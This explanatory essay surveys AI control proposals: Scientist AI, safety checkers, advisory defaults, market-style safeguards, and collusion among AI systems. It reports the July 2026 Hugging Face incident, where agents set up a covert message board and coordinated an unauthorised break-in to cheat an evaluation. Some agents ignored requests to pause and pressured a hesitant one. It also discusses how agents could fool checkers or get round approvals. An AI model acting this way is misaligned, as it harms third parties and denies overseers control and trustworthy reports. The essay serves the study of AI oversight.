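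A user can turn even a perfectly honest predictor into part of an agent. She could write a short program that repeatedly asks it what a skilled person would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next question. The program would then pursue a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that predictors can be used this way and call for technical safeguards, security and law to prevent it.

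### Using predictions to check an agent

Because companies are building agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to check what those agents do. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under each plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if the risk exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old customer records, and the rule forbids harming customers. If "harm" covers only money and physical injury, the action might have a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the rule. If it also covers the loss of personal records, the chance might be 30 per cent. A checker that gives the narrow reading a weight of 0.7 and the broad one 0.3 would estimate a risk of about 9 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it would block the action, even though the action would almost certainly be allowed under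 the more likely reading. This approach lets the company use the checker without first settling on an exact definition of harm. But it also makes the checker cautious, and a company that loses useful work to false alarms will want to raise the threshold.

A capable agent could also look for the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand, and an agent can propose a thousand different ones whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

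1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A low average error rate is therefore not enough against an agent that is trying to get past the checker. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, and that it is not yet clear whether such a check would be safe against an agent that hides its goals. The capability requirement makes the proposal much more ambitious, because someone would have to build a superintelligent predictor before they could check a superintelligent agent.

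They planned to start with the more practical step of fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate and explain risks. In the longer term they wanted to train a predictor from scratch, because a model that first learned to imitate people might also have learned their drives.

### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main theoretical statement so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which sets out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

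Software would first rewrite most of the training text as a record of who claimed what, and when. It would reserve plain statements of fact for measurements, proofs and the results of computations, and for hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. During training, a second component proposes intermediate statements that might explain the data, somewhat like the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Users can later inspect these statements.

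The predictor is trained on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after its release may influence that training. Developers could not keep whichever version proved most accurate in use, since that might favour a version whose predictions had changed events to match them. They could still record what happened and include it in the data for a later training run.

Finally, an ordinary program determines whether to release each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000 without the answer and one in 100 with it, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about ten. The program withholds the answer if this factor exceeds its limit.

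The central result has a simple form:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

All the predictors that training could start from are sorted into bands, so that those in each band have roughly the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 100%, so it would not limit the risk.

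Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. A predictor would have to label one dangerous step after another as safe, and keep its answers consistent, to let a long harmful plan through. If a plan required 30 particular errors, each with an independent one in ten chance, the probability of all 30 occurring would be 10⁻³⁰. They expect C to be moderate because training does not reward these errors for their consequences.

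The weak point is C. The theorem assumes that training does not greatly increase the dangerous share, and the ban on learning from consequences supports this assumption but does not prove it. If the 30 misjudgements had a common cause, such as a goal that had formed inside the network, they would be far from independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever its cause, the pattern of errors would still be rare among predictors with the same training error, so training could favour it only by accident. How likely such an accident is depends on whether the features that make a network good at prediction also tend to produce internal goals. This is an empirical question on which sceptics of Scientist AI would disagree with its designers.

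The guarantee also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, agents built around the predictor, or several predictors interacting. It excludes hazards that left no trace in the data, because it measures danger by what the data give reason to expect. The paper states what the text-rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero has therefore clarified what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but someone still has to show that a predictor built this way can compete with ordinary models.

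### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor without goals can influence events, because people react to forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 90 per cent chance if they panic. They will panic if a trusted system puts the risk above 50 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would then both be accurate once published. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system publishes, but the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

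In general, let f(q) be the probability of an event after somebody publishes the forecast q. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q. This equation has two solutions in the bank example and none in some other situations. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast risk of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, the risk might be 10 per cent after a high forecast and 80 per cent after a low one, so any forecast would be wrong.

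In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer or acted on it. For the bank, this gives a forecast of 5 per cent, and the forecast cannot influence the outcome. This works well for a private question about the bank's accounts, but a regulator about to publish the forecast also needs to know what effect publishing it will have. They suggest that a second copy of the system could estimate that effect without changing the original forecast.

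The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention. The predictor estimates what would follow from each forecast the system might publish, and a separate program looks for one that would still be accurate once published. If there are several, the program chooses by rules that people wrote and can inspect, such as preferring the safer outcome. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest. Somebody still has to decide that a surviving bank is better than a failed one, but that decision is written in readable code instead of neural network weights.

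Bengio and colleagues use an example to show how small influences can add up. A marker starts at zero and moves one step up or down each round. If a system announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be upward, that becomes the true probability. A system that always announces 3/4 moves the marker up by an average of half a step per round, or 50 steps over 100 rounds, and one that always announces 1/4 moves it down by the same amount. Both systems are perfectly accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that either was steering the marker.

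Their remedy is to require symmetry. If nothing in the evidence distinguishes up from down, swapping the two directions should also swap the predictions. A predictor that meets this requirement cannot pull the marker towards 50 from every position, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −50 from the mirror-image positions. It could still pull the marker back to zero, which is its own mirror image. Real situations also have fewer clean symmetries than this one. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries there are, and leave that analysis for later work.

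### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that even if developers could build a safe adviser, agents would displace it. His economic argument is that people usually want something done, so a system that does it is worth more than one that tells them how and waits for them to act. For example, a trading program that needs a person to approve each purchase will lose to one that buys on its own.

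His other reason is that agents learn and think better. Choosing which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which program to run are all actions. A system that learns to make these choices well will become more intelligent than one that only processes what people give it. If he is right, restricting a system to advice would also make the advice worse.

A learner that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works, and any higher dose works too. A learner that chooses which doses to test can start with the middle one, discard half of the range and repeat until it has the answer, which takes ten tests. If the ten doses were picked at random instead, about 170 candidates would remain on average.

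Choosing how to allocate computation helps in a similar way. Suppose a system has 100 units of computing time for ten problems, nine of which need 2 units each and one of which needs 50. Dividing the time equally gives each problem 10 units and solves nine of them. A system that identifies the hard problem and gives it more time can solve all ten with 68 units.

The reply from the services side is that separate systems could make these choices. Bengio's group worked out an example in 2025, though they designed it for scientific research and not as an answer to Branwen. The predictor keeps its probabilities over theories, and a separate generator proposes experiments according to how much each would reduce the uncertainty between them. This reduction is the information gain:

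information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the experiment.

When the search for the lowest dose begins, testing the middle dose gains one bit of information, because its two results are equally likely. Testing the lowest dose gains only about a hundredth of a bit, because that dose will almost certainly fail. The generator would therefore propose the same ten tests as the agent. Bengio and colleagues would train the system by having it imagine an experiment, pick a relevant theory and simulate the result that the theory implies. By repeating this many times, it can learn which experiments are informative before anyone performs a real one. People would then run the proposed experiments or simulate them. An ordinary scheduling program could divide computing time between problems in much the same way.

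This reply answers much of the argument about learning, since it shows that a system can choose its data well without a single component that both chooses and acts. It also creates a new risk, because a generator looking for information might propose tampering with the source of that information. Bengio and colleagues would therefore exclude such experiments and check the rest for harm.

As in AI research, waiting for a person causes a greater relative delay when the machine's part is quick. If a laboratory test takes a day, a researcher who spends ten minutes approving it adds less than 1 per cent to the total time. If a software test takes one second and approval takes a minute, the process takes 61 times as long. A company could avoid the delay by connecting the generator directly to the software that runs the tests. The connected system would then choose actions, carry them out and learn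 from the results, and people could no longer reject an action before it was taken. Branwen's argument is therefore much stronger for programming than for medicine.

Drexler accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading favour direct control by machines, because a delay can lose the contest. He thinks strategy is different, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose between them. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, although it allows for a response within minutes. But leaders who approve a strategy with fast automatic responses have handed over the later decisions, and they may not have foreseen the circumstances that trigger those responses.

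### Advisory mode by default

A more recent proposal is to restrict what AI systems may do without changing the systems themselves. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends that developers keep models in an advisory mode by default. A model would need explicit approval before acting by itself, and the developer would limit how often it could act and log what it did. For the most important actions, such as changes to critical infrastructure, several people would have to approve independently and confirm their identity with physical devices.

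Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, bases this on a simple model of a system's effect on the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C.

I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for control, meaning the actions the system can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. The three terms represent new discoveries, the use of existing know-how, and the direct effects of having power. If I, K and C are all 1, the total is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, whereas halving control reduces it to 1.5. Control matters most in the formula because C is in every term, so the value of this conclusion depends on how well the formula describes real systems. It is at least plausible that a brilliant system that cannot act or communicate has no effect, and that an unintelligent one with authority over a power grid can do great harm.

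Luuk also simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick a useful hypothesis, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In a digital setting where nine in ten hypotheses were useless, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps also needed authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

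Waiting for approvals reduces a faster agent's advantage. If one agent needs 90 days for a job and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 30 days for approvals, they take 120 and 40 days, and the second is only three times as fast. The faster agent then spends most of its time waiting, because its work takes only 10 days.

These results show how approvals slow an agent that respects them. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed systems, and it leaves out the strategies that matter most for the control problem. The simulated agent cannot find a quicker test, get round an authorisation or talk somebody into granting one. Luuk argues separately that a well-designed organisation can limit persuasion, because deceiving one employee is not enough if a second person must check the request through another channel. That protection depends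 on the second person judging the request independently, but she may be relying on advice from the same model.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains. In his simulation, physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, and even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. An agent that works only with software can try many approaches quickly and may get past the safeguards before anyone responds. His examples are financial transfers at machine speed and an agent that uses stolen or borrowed credentials to reconfigure cloud computers. He accepts that restricting control and knowledge cannot reliably stop such an agent when there is no independent physical barrier. The July attack on Hugging Face was of this general kind.

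His answer is to put "physics in the loop", for example by requiring two people to turn keys or confirm a transfer on separate devices. A bank could do this for a few very large payments a day but not for every card purchase, and a software company could not do it for every command a programming agent runs. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode approvals that slow work down. Since companies already use agents heavily for programming, that pressure is likely to be strongest in the digital settings where an advisory default gives the least protection.

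## What happens when separate systems work together

A company could limit each of its AI systems to one job, test each one alone and find no fault. The systems could still cause harm together, because testing them separately misses problems that arise only when they interact.

Some failures of this kind are accidents, which no system tries to cause. Others are collusion, in which separate systems act together against the interests of the people they serve. Collusion is tacit if each system learns that it does better by going along with the others. It is deliberate if the systems communicate or reason about one another to coordinate. Better rules of interaction may be enough to prevent accidents, but a system that colludes deliberately may look for ways around the rules.

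### Accidents among simple systems

Suppose two booksellers use programs to set their prices. One seller has better reviews, so its program charges 1.2 times the rival's price. The other wants to be slightly cheaper, so its program charges 0.99 times the rival's price. Either program would immediately set a sensible price if the rival's price stayed constant. But when the programs respond to each other, both prices are multiplied by 1.2 × 0.99, or about 1.19, in every round of updates. After 20 rounds, a £10 book costs more than £300.

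If the multipliers are a and b, prices rise without limit whenever ab > 1. An inspector who knows only a or only b cannot tell whether that will happen.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to the official inquiry, a fund had used a program to sell a very large number of futures (contracts whose value follows a share index). The program set its selling rate by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. If such a program sells one contract for every ten traded in the previous minute, and each contract then changes hands more than ten times, volume keeps growing even if no new investor wants to buy.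 Futures prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

American prosecutors later charged a trader with placing deceptive orders on the day of the crash. But the programs that amplified the fall were simple and were not designed to crash the market, so limiting each program's intelligence would not have prevented the crash.

### Coordination without messages

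Tacit collusion needs a little more from the systems involved. Imagine two petrol stations that each earn £1,000 a day while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns £1,800 that day, but the other responds, and from then on both earn £400 a day. Let δ be the weight that a pricing program gives to each day's profit relative to the day before. Keeping the price high pays if

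1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,800 + 400δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A program that cares enough about future profit will therefore keep its price high, provided it can see the rival's price and expects a response. The stations exchange no messages, but their customers pay more.

Programs can learn to collude by trial and error. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms that competed repeatedly came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite these simulations and warn that AI agents could learn to coordinate on other harmful strategies in the same way. The simulations show that tacit collusion is possible, but the simulated market was simple and stable, so they don't show how quickly collusion would appear elsewhere.

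There is also some evidence from real petrol stations in Germany. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only if they had local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand would have helped a station without competitors too. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations were using the software.

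In the petrol example, the threat of a response keeps prices high. A system that makes a single decision and remembers nothing cannot carry out such a threat. Developers can therefore make tacit collusion harder by keeping systems from observing one another repeatedly. However, a shop that must change its prices daily cannot avoid repeated decisions.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

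Deliberate collusion would undermine one of the most attractive uses of specialised systems, checking each other's work. If people cannot judge a superhuman answer, they could ask other superhuman systems to criticise it. Many writers on AI safety have dismissed this idea because they expect the systems to collude. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent collusion. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the argument around 1990.

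Drexler assumes that developers can build highly capable question-answering systems and control what information each one receives, but not that any of them is trustworthy. Several systems with different training propose answers to the same question, and others look for faults in those answers. A single critic can expose a deceptive answer, so the deception works only if every critic goes along with it.

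Suppose each of n systems would refuse to take part with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them take part is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5 per cent, this chance falls from 36 per cent with 20 systems to 0.6 per cent with 100. Adding more systems can therefore make the combined answer more trustworthy, even if the individual systems are untrustworthy.

Drexler adds that developers already have practical reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals improve answers, and critics catch honest mistakes as well as deception. Fixed models with no memory of earlier problems give more stable results. Each system needs only the information relevant to its task.

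Sceptics answer that systems much cleverer than their designers could cooperate in ways the designers did not foresee. The systems might not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. They also would not need the same goals, because two systems with different goals can both prefer a share of the world's resources to continued human control.

The incentives of a single critic show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the critic gains r by exposing a deceptive answer, or b if it keeps quiet and the deception succeeds, which happens with probability p. Keeping quiet pays if

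pb > r.

With 100 systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that the other 99 all keep quiet is about 0.6 per cent, so b must be more than 160 times r for collusion to be worthwhile. A critic with ambitions for the distant future might value a successful takeover at far more than 160 times its score, but a critic that cares only about its score on the present question has nothing so valuable to gain. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for systems with bounded goals, although a penalty for failed collusion would also help.

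Drexler considers a worst case in which every system infers that others like it exist and looks for a way to join them. He replies that systems this perceptive would also infer that there are judges and competitors unlike themselves, and conclude that collusion was risky. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". But his own reply also depends on the assumption that some of the systems really are different.

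### When the systems are copies of a few models

Many apparently separate systems are copies of the same few general-purpose models with different instructions or a little extra training, so their decisions are not independent. If each system has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none of 100 independent systems refuses is 0.6 per cent. If the 100 systems are copies of three models, and all copies of a model always make the same choice, that chance rises to 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

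Drexler's 2019 report lists five conditions that help or disrupt collusion, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds one about communication. Using copies affects most of them:

| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Effect of using copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Many systems, but few independent decisions |
| Systems that refuse | Collusion works without them | A single refusal is enough to stop it | None, since this depends on the task |
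| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Systems are similar by default |
| Communication | Any pair can communicate | Information flows through limited channels | Copies may need fewer words |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, mostly hidden | None, since this depends on how people use the systems |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared | Not shared | Copies can guess how the others will reason |

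Tomašev and colleagues describe the same similarity as an advantage for a team of agents, since copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. A company that wants its agents both to cooperate smoothly and to expose each other has conflicting goals.

Developers can restore some of the diversity by giving critics different information than the systems they check receive, rewarding critics for finding faults, or using another company's model as the critic. They would then need to test whether the critics still miss the same faults as the systems they check, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

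### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved many agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

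The sandboxes could all use the same internal service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent that was stuck used this service to leave a request for help that others could find. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

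The agents developed a division of labour. One became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents adopted signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, and others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little budget left.

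On 11 July, after an agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others switched to the attack, eventually bringing the total to about 700. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the evaluation. They thought the scorer would check how they had found their answers. The attack would not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answers, which most of the agents already had.

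OpenAI had ended up with nearly all the conditions that Drexler says help collusion. An internal research model did most of the work. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research who took part in the investigation, estimates in his summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5 per cent. The agents could see each other's messages for days. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not quickly join the attack, but it could go ahead without them.

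METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. The investigators suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, limiting communication will restrain copies less than it would restrain unrelated systems, because copies can tell each other much more in a few words.

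None of this directly tests the arrangement Drexler recommends, because OpenAI had given these agents the same kind of task and had not assigned any of them to expose the others. The incident is better evidence that a developer can unintentionally create conditions that favour collusion.

Training also made cooperation more likely. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the internal model's training was meant to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication started when models carried over habits from tasks on which they were allowed to work together. Models without such training might not have cooperated, but companies have good commercial reasons to train agents to collaborate.

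The agents got in each other's way and some ignored requests to pause, so the group was far from acting as a single mind. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be manipulated if they do not question goals passed on by others. A group can therefore override one agent's caution, and testing that agent alone would not reveal this.

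The group formed again after it was broken up. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and in early July their heavy use of the software service caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board the next day. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant this was. The company did not find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

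These findings come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For much of this analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The counts are therefore estimates, but the broad account is credible because OpenAI's own report agrees with it on the main points.

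### General ability from a patchwork of agents

METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. It added that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They use a financial report as an example of how this could begin. One agent coordinates the work and asks another to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs programs to analyse trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that the group can produce even if no member could do so alone. With enough different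 skills in the network, the same process could cover nearly any cognitive task.

They expect economic pressure to build such networks, because companies that use cheap specialists will want software that sends each task to a suitable one. Common communication standards make agents cheaper to connect. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it becomes almost free, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

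Drexler's services also combine into something general, but in his account people design the combinations and decide what they are for. A patchwork could arise without anyone deciding to build it. It might develop gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for coordinating them. It might not need a central coordinator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

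People could be part of the patchwork without being in control of it. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a network of agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts for narrow jobs or for work that needs a body. They would still count this as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. Such a network would reverse the arrangement that supporters of specialised machines want, because the machines would choose the goals and use people as specialists.

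A patchwork would also be hard to recognise. Developers can give a single model a set of tests before releasing it, but nobody releases a network that has grown by itself. The number of possible combinations makes thorough testing impossible. Among n agents there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which comes to 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand, and most jobs would involve more than two agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for signs instead. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into a stable group that exchanges a lot of information.

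The hypothesis is an argument about where technology and markets could lead, and the paper reports no experiment in which general capability emerged this way. One of its premises has also weakened. The paper supports its claim that no single agent is close to general by noting that most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. As individual agents become more general, a network of broadly capable agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, is a likelier danger than a patchwork of narrow ones.

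### Safeguards modelled on markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other inside a controlled market whose rules discourage harmful behaviour. The market's design would be the main layer of protection, alongside minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation such as legal liability and insurance.

The market would connect to the outside world only through channels that its operators define and monitor, and people would approve important actions. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant record would let investigators trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. Barriers inside the market would keep some kinds of agent apart. For example, an agent that runs code would have to use a monitored gateway to send a request to one that retrieves data.

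Other rules would use financial incentives. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition, because the repetition makes the database less useful to everyone else. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage the floods of rapid requests that could lead to something like a flash crash. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

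The size of the deposit depends on how often the overseer detects misconduct. If misconduct brings a gain g, and the overseer detects it with probability d, a deposit D is a deterrent only if

dD > g.

The deposit would have to exceed £100,000 if the gain were £10,000 and the chance of detection were 10 per cent. Many honest businesses could not afford this. It would also do little to deter agents like those in July, some of which put their own tasks at risk to benefit the group.

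Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market if, for instance, the number of transactions rose suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues would let full activity resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. OpenAI's outage in early July shows why this matters, because the company restarted its tests without understanding that the agents had been cooperating.

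Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using many systems instead of one, because people can regulate the interactions between agents more easily than they can understand the inner workings of a single mind. This is true only of interactions that go through official channels. The agents in July communicated through a service that nobody had designed for messages. A market would therefore need reliable barriers before its prices and records could help much, but every opening that makes the market useful also gives agents a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and add that agents could produce more requests than people can check.

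They rely on several layers because no single one is likely to be enough, and they note that this works best if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss a tenth of dangerous events would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all depended on copies of the same model and therefore missed the same events. Using different models for the agents, judges and monitors would reduce this risk, but few companies can train a leading model, so a market operator may not have many to choose from.

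## People with machine help as the decision-makers

Every safeguard described so far leaves some decisions to people, who approve plans, choose between options or order a halt. If the machines are far more capable than the people, those decisions may offer little protection. Supporters of specialised machines reply that people would have machines of their own, and that people aided by AI would be much harder for an AI acting by itself to outmatch.

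### The human chief executive and the AI one

Two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, give the fullest version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who employs AI engineers and consults AI advisers. In the other, AI does everything, including running the firm. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

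The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game, a bridge design or a program that has to pass certain tests. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for it until the company has carried it out. A system with short-term goals may still act by itself, so the category is wider than tool AI and includes driverless cars and trading programs.

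Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if two conditions held: some powerful AI had long-term goals, and no AI without such goals could be powerful in several important fields. They accept that the first may come true but doubt the second. If systems with short-term goals are nearly as useful, people can use them to defend themselves. For example, people with good programming tools could prove that far more software is secure, which would protect it against human criminals and AI.

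Barak and Edelman also compare an AI that advises a company's leaders with one that serves as chief executive. The adviser proposes a decision and explains how it would improve some figure that people understand. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that become clear only from an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board could not check such a strategy and would benefit only by following it to the end, so it would have to trust the machine blindly. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would refuse, because even human chief executives are hard to evaluate.

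The researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument the same year in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She points out that what people can do changes as their tools improve. An AI agent that makes pictures would work far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator.

Grace thinks agents might keep some advantages over people with tools. If training always produces agents, there may be no tools with the same abilities. An agent can also choose every step with the final goal in view, whereas a tool handles only its own part of the job. Finally, an agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic will compare supermarket prices more often than someone who needs a calculator. But Grace expects this advantage to matter mainly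 for brief, fast and unimportant tasks, since a few seconds spent finding a calculator make little difference to someone buying a house.

If agents are only slightly better than people with tools, they might still displace people, but slowly enough for governments to respond, for instance by subsidising human involvement. Employers would also have a reason to prefer people with tools wherever they could not verify an agent's aims.

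Drexler wants leaders to choose strategies from options that machines suggest. He argues that as leaders hand over higher and higher decisions, the risks grow and the benefits shrink. A leader in a hurry could scan the options and make a gut choice, and he thinks events will rarely demand a completely new strategy faster than that, especially if leaders have prepared with superhuman advice. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless other people remove them. He may well be right about what leaders will want, but a gut choice from a machine's list gives them little control, since most of the decision lies in what goes on the list.

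### Foresight in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman doubt the value of an AI chief executive mainly because the distant future is so hard to predict. A standard model of chaotic systems shows how quickly extra ability can stop paying. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every D days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. It then stays useful for

T = D × log₂(E/e) days.

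If errors double every two days, a forecaster who starts with an error a thousand times smaller can predict only about 20 days further ahead. Weather forecasting roughly follows this pattern. Elaborate computer models do much better than simple rules over days to weeks, but their advantage fades after that. Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly, though they don't claim that these meet the formal definition of chaos. If they are right, a large increase in intelligence would produce much better engineering but only slightly better ten-year plans.

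But strategy depends on more than forecasting. A firm that cannot predict next year can still react sooner than its rivals when next year comes, and small advantages add up over many decisions. A gambler with a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent, equal bets has about an 89 per cent chance of finishing ahead. AI Impacts also notes that being better than the opponent helps in a contest, however far both are from perfect play. The argument from unpredictability is therefore good against an AI that relies on long, intricate plots, but weaker against one that is slightly better at most things and much quicker.

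One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also questioned their division of labour. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, though, think mostly about the next quarter. If scientific research requires long-term planning, developers who want AI scientists will have a reason to build long-term planners.

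### Test scores and powerful jobs

Barak and Edelman look for further evidence in who leads organisations now. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took an intelligence test when the army assessed them for military service. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores, which run from 1 to 9, to later occupations. Barak and Edelman reproduce these averages:

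| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

The chief executives of the largest firms earned three times as much as doctors but had scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership, because leaders clearly do not come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

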